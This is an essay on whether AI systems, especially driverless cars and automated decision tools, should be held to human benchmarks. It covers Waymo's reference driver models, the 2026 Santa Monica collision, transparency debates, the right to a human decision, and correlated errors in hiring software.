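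Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, begins with a power cut in San Francisco that left traffic lights dark across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at junctions to ask remote staff for confirmation, and the staff could not keep up. The stalled cars were on the local news, although none had crashed and Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. Crashes with human drivers kill about 115 people a day on average in the United States, and these deaths rarely make the news. Slotkin argues that nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. He concludes that this double standard leads to more deaths by slowing the adoption of safer cars.

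The blackout is an imperfect example for Slotkin. Human drivers got through the dark junctions by going around the stalled cars, so this fault counts against the machines even when they are judged against humans. Human drivers also rarely have this kind of fault, because thousands of them do not all stop to wait for the same office to answer. Slotkin could still reply that a traffic jam matters much less than the large reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports.

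The comparison with a drug trial has weaknesses too. A trial normally assigns patients to treatments at random, but a robotaxi company chooses its cities and roads. A successful trial also supports only the drug tested, not every drug of the same type, and Slotkin himself says that not all driverless cars are the same. He also co-founded a venture firm that invests in healthcare. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the New York Times essay sounded as if Waymo had paid for it. His insult is not evidence, but the doctors' more recent campaign partly addresses the concern. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the doctors' letter calls for standard federal reporting by every company, so that people can compare the cars' safety, and for states to allow the cars where the data support it.

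### The dispute about transparency

People want decisions to be explainable as well as accurate. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said that nobody should deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that this is a double standard, since judges and loan officers cannot give such explanations either.

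People can usually give reasons for their decisions, but those may not be the reasons that led to them. A loan officer may trust an applicant because he is well dressed, then cite the applicant's income as the reason. Judges sometimes decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent. Research cited by Zerilli and colleagues found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges and jurors to a similar extent. Appeals do not solve the problem, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's assessment of a witness's credibility.

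Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. A physical explanation refers to matter and forces, a design explanation to how the parts work together, and an intentional explanation to beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, her friends do not ask for a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of algorithmic decisions should likewise give the kind of reasons people give. For example, an insurer could tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

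They allow one large exception, saying that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if AI became significantly more accurate and less discriminatory than people. This makes it harder to defend the best machines with their argument. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that we should explain an algorithm's behavior by its design rather than by beliefs and intentions. Their first example is the crash of a Lion Air Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. Saying that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down does not help anyone prevent the next crash. Engineers need to know that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which failed. Design explanations can matter for people too, as when a neurological disorder makes someone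 shout obscenities, but we often cannot obtain them because we understand the brain so poorly. Algorithms are easier to inspect and change, so Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what they do.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's second argument concerns what they call proper black boxes. An image-recognition network might detect dogs by combining the colours of several pixels in a formula that corresponds to nothing we have a word for. We could not say what such a network "believes" about dogs. Other software can produce a simpler account of the network's decision, but we may be unable to check whether that account matches what the network did. They think a design explanation is then all we have.

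The Boeing argument is convincing for accident investigators, but a customer who wants cheaper insurance has different needs. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, defends the human standard for official decisions because it keeps the agency responsible and lets citizens question it in ordinary language. Both positions can be right if the citizen gets reasons she can use and the investigator gets access to the software. Requiring more transparency from software than from people may not be a double standard. After a crash, investigators test a human pilot's blood and check how long he had slept, which is about as close as they can get to inspecting how he works. If the same rule applied to both, that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible, software would have to meet a higher standard because more transparency is feasible for it.

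The argument about black boxes is weaker. A list of the network's layers and weights would not explain why an applicant was rejected, so a design explanation does not replace the reasons she is missing. If she is entitled to reasons, the better conclusion is that the agency should use a different system.

Zerilli and colleagues' argument also has a gap. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, but denies that it is therefore a mistake to want more transparent AI. If two restaurants have equally dirty kitchens, an inspector would still be right to tell either of them to clean up. If judges often cannot say why they decided as they did, that may be a reason to ask more of judges too.

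## The view that doing better than humans is not enough

Some people extend Hill's point about dirty kitchens beyond transparency, and argue that a machine can outperform humans and still not be good enough. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023), two legal scholars criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines will improve on them. They think this argument ignores the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Others object for different reasons, such as who gets hurt or how many employers use the same software, and any of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong.

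### Someone to answer for the mistake

When a driver kills a pedestrian, the police can question her, a court can convict her, and she can apologize to the family. Nothing comparable is possible with a car's software, and a lower death rate does not make up for that. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person seems to deserve the blame.

Blame for a crash may fall on the person closest to it. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recounts that Uber had disabled its self-driving system's emergency braking before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The company relied on a safety driver to step in. She could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and federal investigators criticised her for not paying attention. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, borrow the term "moral crumple zone"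 for a human operator who shields a faulty system from blame, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact.

Something similar could happen in an office. Nevada planned to have AI draft its rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, according to an account quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), she would revise the ruling and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Signing would be much less trouble than disagreeing, so a claimant who later asked for the referee's reasons might be given only the software's.

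Automation need not leave a gap in responsibility, because the law can settle in advance who answers for a machine. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, want the manufacturer to be responsible when a computer drives. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes letting individuals challenge AI decisions through a procedure modelled on due process. A company cannot feel remorse or go to prison, so these proposals do not replace everything that a human culprit provides. But in the earlier example, going back to human drivers would lead to 80 more deaths a year, and it would be hard to justify those deaths on the grounds that each had a culprit. The argument therefore supports making somebody answer for the machine's mistakes, but it gives little reason to reject a much safer machine.

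### The right to a human decision

Some laws go further and entitle people to have a person decide. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines four possible justifications for such a right and concludes that none supports it in general.

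Accuracy is the least promising reason to prefer human decisions, since Huq thinks machines often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can do. Mistakes by either may fall more heavily on one racial group, and going back to people could add more mistakes.

Another justification is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves and give their side of the story. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision-maker. Criminal defendants usually take part through lawyers, and there may be little dignity in having a hurried official go through your failings. His most difficult case is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

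Huq replies that people without a good case will appeal too. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, and so do 200 of the other 950. If the official who hears the appeals is right 80% of the time, she will correct 32 wrongful refusals but also overturn 40 correct ones, so errors will rise from 50 to 58. Huq would rather spend the money on auditing and improving the software.

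My example treats all errors as equally bad, which is questionable. Refusing a home to someone who is entitled to one may be much worse than housing someone who narrowly fails to qualify. In that case, the 58 errors could be preferable to the 50. Appeals can also show auditors where to look, as Huq concedes.

The third justification is that software judges people by what is true of others like them. Huq discusses a laptop that shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she can see it. If both are wrong, the owner was unlucky, but the friend may have a problem with her eyesight. Courts have reason to want the friend's kind of evidence when they decide whether someone committed an offence, because punishing people for what others like them usually do will not deter anyone. Huq thinks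 this matters less for bail or parole, where the question is what someone will do. He adds that machines can use facts about individuals, and that people often rely on generalisations.

Finally, human decision-makers can slow the state down or help the law develop. Huq accepts that these may be real benefits, but thinks there are more direct ways to secure them than giving each individual a right to a human decision.

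Judges may also exercise less individual judgement than one might think. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They set aside the cases that no good simple model could explain. For 17 of the magistrates, a short series of questions about matters such as age and previous warrants reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions. But different magistrates followed different formulas. In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A right to a human decision there is therefore a right to a decision that depends partly on which magistrate hears the case.

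The unexplained cases made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's total. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found errors in the records, charges from outside the county, and personal details missing from the court data. A person can add something in these cases, and Manchanda and colleagues say defendants will always need people to turn to when an algorithm makes a mistake.

Huq suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which requires at least sound training data and compliance with industry standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his argument as a demand for better decisions, whether people or machines make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) likewise concludes that the existing right "has failed on all counts", and wants the law to protect human agency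 by other means.

I find Huq convincing about routine predictions. He exempts decisions with an ethical component, mainly because he thought machines would not be able to make them in the foreseeable future. That reason depends on the technology of 2020, so anyone who wants to keep the exemption now needs a moral argument.

### Who bears the remaining harm

Koopman and Widen imagine that automated driving halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The table gives invented figures for this case (cars A) and for another kind of car (cars B).

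| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Cars A | Cars B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 150 | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone else | 850 | 200 | 280 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Pedestrians' share | 15% | 60% | 30% |

Pedestrians make up a larger share of the dead with either kind of car than with human drivers, but only cars A kill more of them. Cars B make everyone safer, though they help pedestrians less than others. That may be a reason to improve the cars, but it would be perverse to protect pedestrians by going back to human drivers, who kill 30 more pedestrians than cars B do. The European expert group's rule that no category of road user may end up at greater risk would exclude cars A and allow cars B.

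The case against cars A is strong because many of the extra victims would never have ridden in one. But rejecting these cars would save 150 pedestrians and lead to 650 other deaths. Koopman and Widen would treat safety as a set of constraints that a car must satisfy, instead of a total to minimise. This is a sensible way to make engineers fix the problem, but if they could not, somebody would still have to decide how many other deaths to accept to uphold the constraint.

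Even cars B would kill some people who would have survived with humans driving. Nobody knows beforehand who those people will be, as with the German commission's rule for reducing injuries, so this is a weak objection on its own.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment in hiring. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed four million job applications screened by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants with online games. Its software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones. The ratio between these rates is 0.90, which passes the usual American test, since only a ratio below 0.8 normally prompts an investigation. But the test is meant to be applied to each job separately. When the researchers did this, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications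 from Black applicants.

### No credit for a good average

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a car that runs a red light in a city and kills a pedestrian on a crossing while the person who switched on its automated system sleeps, as the manufacturer had invited him to do. A human driver who did this might be charged with negligent homicide, and 40 years of perfect driving could affect her sentence but not her guilt. Koopman and Widen write that somebody who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They conclude that a manufacturer should not escape blame for the red light by showing that its cars have halved the death rate.

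Negligence ordinarily means carelessness or inattention, which *Mind the Gaps* (2025) says only human minds can have. Koopman and Widen avoid this difficulty by defining negligence as behaviour that falls short of the care an ordinarily prudent person would take. On their definition, a court can consider whether running the light was negligent without attributing a state of mind to the software.

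A more serious difficulty is that judging one crash differs from deciding whether to license a fleet. A hospital that negligently injures a patient has to compensate her, but it does not have to close if it treats thousands of others well. Similarly, a manufacturer could pay for every negligent crash and keep its cars on the road. The argument is therefore much stronger when applied to liability than to licensing.

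Negligence does affect licensing when it is part of the design. Tesla programmed some cars to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and had to recall them. Koopman and Widen would object even if rolling stops reduced crashes overall, because they think a company that dislikes a traffic law should lobby to change it. They also warn against judging safety by legal fault alone. If other drivers hit robotaxis from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, the robotaxis are causing a problem even if they are never legally at fault.

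### Better than which alternative?

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that, in the 1980s, used its past admissions decisions to develop a program for sorting applications. The program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. Comparing it with the selectors would have revealed little wrong, even though the applicants needed a better program or better selectors.

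Koopman and Widen describe a less obvious version of this problem, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose the average human-driven car kills ten people per billion miles. New cars with automatic emergency braking kill seven when people drive them and nine when the computer does. The manufacturer can truthfully say that its computer-driven cars are 10% safer than the average human-driven car, although fewer people would die if its customers drove themselves. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall in which early adopters of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off.

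Even if robotaxis were as safe as human drivers, they could also lead to more deaths by attracting passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. Sometimes nobody needs to make the decision, as with Jaques's guardrails.

One compromise is to have a machine assist a person, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Huq saw no strong evidence of this with machine learning in 2020, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites studies of it in medicine, recruitment and public administration. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough, because the causes include the system's design and the organisation in which people use it. An assisted person may therefore do worse than the machine alone, and is a separate alternative to test.

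The obvious reply is that an alternative has to be available. An official deciding on a robotaxi permit this year cannot choose a railway that nobody has funded, but can still ask whether the same car would be safer with a person driving it.

### One model, ten employers

Suppose you are well qualified for a job and apply to ten employers, each of which has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting you. It matters a great deal whether their mistakes are independent.

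| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful rejections | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that nobody wrongly rejects you | 35% | 90% |
| Chance that all ten wrongly reject you | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |

If ten employers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. That chance rises to 10% if they all use the same model and it judges the applicant the same way each time, because the first rejection guarantees the other nine. An employer that compared the model with its own recruiter would find a 10% error rate for both and see no reason to worry.

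Real screening software falls between these extremes. In the pymetrics data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten. The software rejected 42% of applications on average. Even if it had rejected half, only about one applicant in 1,000 would have received ten rejections had the decisions been independent. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. They found about as many across-the-board rejections as independent decisions would produce.

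A few employers in the pymetrics data used identical models, but similar results probably arose more often because applicants' game scores stayed on file for 330 days and counted towards later applications. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But people would have to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes.

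Language models may cause similar problems, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Two employers could therefore reject the same people even if they bought their models from different companies.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer the best defence of shared models. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and employers fill every job, 10 people will not get one, however many algorithms employers use. An employer whose first choice has gone elsewhere will move down the list, so one rejection need not lead to others. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single model makes discrimination easier to detect and correct.

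This is a good reply to the claim that shared models create unemployment, but it works less well where the number of places is not fixed. Car insurers, for example, can usually cover anyone who meets their criteria, so ten insurers using the same faulty model could all reject someone whom at least one would have accepted if they had used different models.

Hedden and Raghavan also concede that several different algorithms can collectively use more information than one. In a model they discuss, each of two firms does better by switching from its own algorithm to a more accurate shared one, whatever the other firm does. But the two firms together may hire better people if both keep their own algorithms. Combining many algorithms into one might solve this problem, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether it is practical.

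Shared errors matter for driving too. In San Francisco they stalled cars at dark junctions, but they can do more harm than that. Koopman and Widen point out that one bad software update could cause a cluster of serious crashes before the manufacturer could withdraw it. The fleet's earlier good record would have given little warning.

### Which objections reject the comparison

The objections about victims, alternatives, negligence and scale would not apply to a machine that harmed fewer people in every group, did better than every available alternative, never drove negligently and made no correlated errors. They are therefore reasons for a fuller comparison that covers groups, individual acts, realistic alternatives and whole systems as well as average error rates.

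We can also compare machines with humans on much of what the argument about responsibility covers. We could find out how often people wronged by a machine get an explanation, a correction or compensation, and how often people wronged by an official do. A benefits office with accurate software but no working appeals process might do badly on this measure.

The remaining belief is that some decisions belong to people, however well a machine would make them. This does reject the comparison between machines and humans, since no error rate could count against it. Huq admits that he cannot fully answer someone who simply holds that a legitimate state must involve citizens personally in its decisions about them, although he does not find the idea compelling. The belief seems more plausible for a prison sentence than for an insurance quote, and it gives hardly any reason to want a human to do the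 braking in a car.

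## Which human should a machine be compared with?

Anyone who compares machines with humans has to say which humans they mean. The average driver is a lower standard than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Suppose drivers are distracted or impaired for 10% of the miles they cover. In that state they cause ten crashes per million miles, and the rest of the time they cause one. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. A driverless car that causes 1.5 has about 21% fewer crashes than the average driver and 50% more than an attentive, unimpaired one. Its manufacturer could accurately cite the first figure, and its critics the second.

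### Five benchmarks

Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, considered three benchmarks for driverless cars before reporting in 2022: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and the average driver. According to the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), everyone who responded to the commissions wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but beyond that their opinions differed. The commissions recommended that the transport secretary set the standard. Engineers have since added a fourth benchmark, an ideal driver who never looks away from the road. A fifth option is an exemplary professional.

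| Benchmark | What it asks of the car | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | Fewer or milder crashes than human drivers have overall | Crash records from comparable roads |
| Careful and competent driver | The driving of someone skilled, attentive and sober | Driving tests, or simulated conflicts |
| Driver who causes no at-fault crash | No crash for which the car is to blame | Findings of fault by courts or insurers |
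| Always-attentive driver | Responses as good as those of someone who never looks away | A reference driver model |
| Exemplary professional | The judgement of someone whose job demands high standards | Assessment by people in that profession |

The average driver is the easiest benchmark to state, and studies of robotaxi fleets often use it. But a fleet has to drive a very long way before its crash rate can be estimated reliably, so this benchmark is little help to an official deciding whether to allow a new car on the road.

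A benchmark of never causing a crash is stricter for a fleet than for a person. Plenty of people never cause one, but someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years covers only 500,000 miles. A fleet that covers 100 million miles a year would have to complete 200 such lifetimes every year without causing a crash. In another way the benchmark is too lenient, because it ignores crashes that somebody else caused but a good driver would have avoided.

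The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that the careful and competent driver is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain. This benchmark requires a court to make a judgement and sets no numerical threshold. When the department called for evidence in 2025, some respondents said that case law contains no absolute standard of careless or dangerous driving. The Department for Transport's summary of responses (2026) does include one figure, 1.6 seconds, as the time that courts consider reasonable for a driver to perceive a hazard and respond.

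The phrase "careful and competent driver" can describe very different drivers. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering how to assess automated lane-keeping, defines it as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. That standard is closer to an exemplary professional than to someone who merely avoids prosecution.

### The rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They require a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The draft introduced this requirement "as a general concept", so manufacturers still need a way to show that their cars meet it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management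 system, test their cars in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring them after deployment. The European Union, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States support the rules. UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but the Department for Transport had expected early 2027.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making driverless cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer than they would be without the cars. The act allows a higher standard than the careful and competent driver, but the draft principles, published on 17 June 2026, set that driver's level of safety as the minimum.

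The department defends this standard on the grounds that it is already higher than the average driver's and matches the UN rules. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours respondents suggested for one, such as adapting to unexpected circumstances, were much the same as those they expected of a careful driver. It thinks extra requirements would delay the cars and the safety benefits it expects from them.

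Some of the 80 respondents to the call for evidence objected that the standard accepts the current number of deaths on British roads. This objection seems wrong, because careless drivers cause many of those deaths. In the example above, if everybody drove as well as the careful driver, crashes would fall by 47%. A better objection is that a car that has sensors on every side and never gets tired should drive better than a person. A manufacturer could meet the standard while leaving out an affordable improvement that would save lives. Other respondents thought cars should not be compared with people at all, and wanted the government to look at outcomes instead.

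The department's claim that no higher standard exists is less convincing, because it notes elsewhere that one operator already compares its cars with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired. The department adds that this driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions", but this mainly shows that the definitions are loose.

The draft's ten principles mostly describe how the cars should behave, such as by responding to hazards early and driving predictably. The draft sets no numerical target, such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers, because Britain has no large driverless fleets to supply the data, police records of collisions are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures arrive too late for a decision about whether to authorise a car. Any human data used for comparison should come from similar places and represent sober, attentive and law-abiding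 British drivers. Under a separate principle, the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

The department assumes that cars that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. We make a similar assumption when we let a teenager drive alone after a short test. The assumption is riskier with software, which can drive impeccably for months and then stop at every dark junction in a city. The transport secretary will have to report on the cars' performance each year, which should reveal such problems, but only after the cars are on the road.

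The consultation closed on 9 September (BIBA, 2026). ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions and objective metrics (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry complained that they set no requirements for the people who repair the cars and recalibrate their sensors. The government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

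### How reference driver models work

A reference driver model is a computer model of how a specified kind of human driver would respond in a given traffic conflict. Engineers can run the model and a car's software through the same simulated emergency and compare the results. If the model represents a careful driver, the comparison gives an approximate measure of whether the software meets that standard.

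Waymo's best-known model of a human driver is called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it to help decide whether cars are ready to drive without a human on board. Waymo's engineers simulate situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. NIEON uses data on human drivers to estimate when an attentive person would react. It then simulates that person braking, swerving left and swerving right, and takes the best outcome, although a real driver would have to choose without knowing how each would turn out.

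The car has to do at least as well as NIEON across each group of similar scenarios, though not in every individual scenario. The scenarios are grouped by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. A car that handled trucks very well but cyclists badly would fail, even if its overall average was good.

No human drives as consistently as NIEON, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road, for example to adjust the heating. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's researchers replaced the driver who had to respond with either Waymo's software or NIEON. In 16 simulated conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.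 The sample is small and comes from one area, but NIEON is a much harder standard to beat than the average driver.

An important limitation of NIEON, which Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the simulated human starts from whatever the car was doing before the conflict began. If a car passes a playground at 40 mph, the simulated human also passes it at 40 mph. The comparison therefore tests how well the car reacts, but not whether a good driver would have been going more slowly.

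In 2026 Waymo introduced a more elaborate model called ReD (Reference Driver), based on research in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that explains behaviour as an attempt to minimise surprise. According to the theory, people seek situations they expect and prefer, which for a driver means making progress, staying in lane and not crashing.

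Suppose an oncoming car begins to drift into the driver's lane. The simulated driver receives only what a person could see, which is how big the other car looks and how fast it appears to grow, rather than its exact position and speed. It also misses growth below a certain threshold. The model uses this information to update its beliefs about where the other car is and what it is doing, then projects many possible paths. At first, most of these keep the other car in its own lane, because drivers normally assume that others will follow the rules. Once the other car breaks the rules, paths that break them further become more likely.

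At each time step, the model calculates how badly the driver's current plan is likely to turn out and adds the result to a running total of surprise. The driver makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 10 and three successive steps add 1, 3 and 7, the driver makes a new plan at the third step, when the total reaches 11. A truck that suddenly filled the lane might add 10 in one step and trigger a new plan immediately. This reproduces the human delay between seeing something odd and reacting to it.

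To make the new plan, the model samples a limited number of combinations of steering, braking and accelerating, and selects the one with the lowest expected free energy. This score is low when a plan is likely to produce the outcomes the driver prefers and to reduce uncertainty. The driver also needs 0.2 seconds to move a foot between the pedals. The process repeats as the situation develops.

Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to match human behaviour in two types of conflict, then tested it on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those recorded for people in a driving simulator. It also reproduced human failures. In one version of the drifting-car scenario, most people crashed, probably because they could not tell where the other car would go. The model crashed in 82% of its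 attempts. When the researchers increased the number of plans it evaluated tenfold, the crash rate fell to 52%, so its human-like driving results partly from how few plans it can evaluate in the time available.

This is impressive as psychology, but it doesn't establish which human the model represents. Waymo describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent driver, while the study shows that the model behaves like ordinary people driving in a simulator. Perhaps those people were driving carefully and competently and the situation was too hard. In that case a court might excuse a person who crashed, but a regulator could still expect a self-driving car to do better.

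Waymo also says that ReD can show how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. If so, it would remove NIEON's main limitation. The three scenarios in the published study are a weak test of this claim because another car started the conflict in each, and none involved a pedestrian.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reports that the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned a corner. The girl got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and crossed quickly from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17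 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. The company's model indicated that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so it is more than five times as high at 14 mph as at 6 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick reaction may have spared the girl a serious injury.

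Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who warned against relying on average crash rates, did not think this settled the matter. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he said that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand, or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

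Waymo and Koopman compare the car with different human drivers. Waymo did not name its model, but it described a fully attentive driver "in this same situation," which is what NIEON simulates. That driver would also have been approaching at 17 mph. Koopman's driver would have been going more slowly before the girl appeared.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the attentive human takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, an impact at 14 mph means the girl was about 8.9 metres ahead when she came into view. The human travels 7.6 metres before braking and has only 1.3 metres left to slow down. The table changes only the human's approach speed.

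| Driver | Approach speed | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo car (reported by Waymo) | 17 mph | Under 6 mph |
| Attentive human (Waymo's model) | 17 mph | 14 mph |
| Same human, slower approach | 15 mph | About 8 mph |
| Same human, slower still | 12 mph | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, slowing by 5 mph would have helped the girl more than Waymo's faster reaction did. The one-second reaction time is my guess, but a human approaching at 12 mph would also stop in time with a reaction time of 0.8 or 1.5 seconds, if we recalculate the distance each time to fit Waymo's 14 mph. The calculation ignores the girl's movement, so it doesn't account for a slower car arriving later, when she might already have crossed.

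None of this proves Koopman right. The car was well under the speed limit, and people can easily say after a collision that a careful driver would have gone more slowly. Measuring how fast people drive past that spot at drop-off time would show what ordinary drivers do, but they may not be careful. A fair answer also depends on what the car could detect before the girl came into view. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, asked Waymo to release the video for a similar reason.

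The regulator's investigation is closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. NHTSA opened it on 28 January with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), to examine whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and will also examine how the cars are meant to behave around schools and what this one did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and had not determined the probable cause by early September 2026. In November, the regulator opened another inquiry into how Waymo cars behave around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), but that inquiry is not a finding about the Santa Monica collision.

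### Reasonable people and good professionals

American courts judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, wants AI researchers to apply the same test to their systems' behaviour. The reasonable person differs from the average person, who may occasionally do things a reasonable person would not, such as text while driving.

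One of Rane's examples is an English case from 1837 in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and, when his neighbour repeatedly warned him that it could catch fire, said he would chance it. A court in such a case asks whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected. Rane argues that a history of erratic behaviour does not excuse a person from this standard, and should not excuse an AI model or the people responsible for it either.

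Rane also argues that the type of mistake matters, not just the number. Suppose one pharmacy program makes ten mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions, all confusions between drugs with similar names. Another makes only five, but each is a dose a hundred times too high. Pharmacists know to check for similar names, so they may catch most of the first program's mistakes, but they might miss an absurd dose because they don't expect one from a program that is usually right. This is a good reason to look beyond error rates, but the strangeness of a machine's mistakes should not by itself count against it. If pharmacists caught all five absurd doses and missed two of the ten confusions, the program with the stranger mistakes would be safer.

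It is less clear what "similar circumstances" means for a machine. A car with cameras on every side can detect things behind it that a reasonable person could not see. If the circumstances include the cameras, the standard becomes stricter as the technology improves, which is what many critics of the British draft want. Similarly, the law already holds a surgeon treating a wound to a higher standard than a passer-by.

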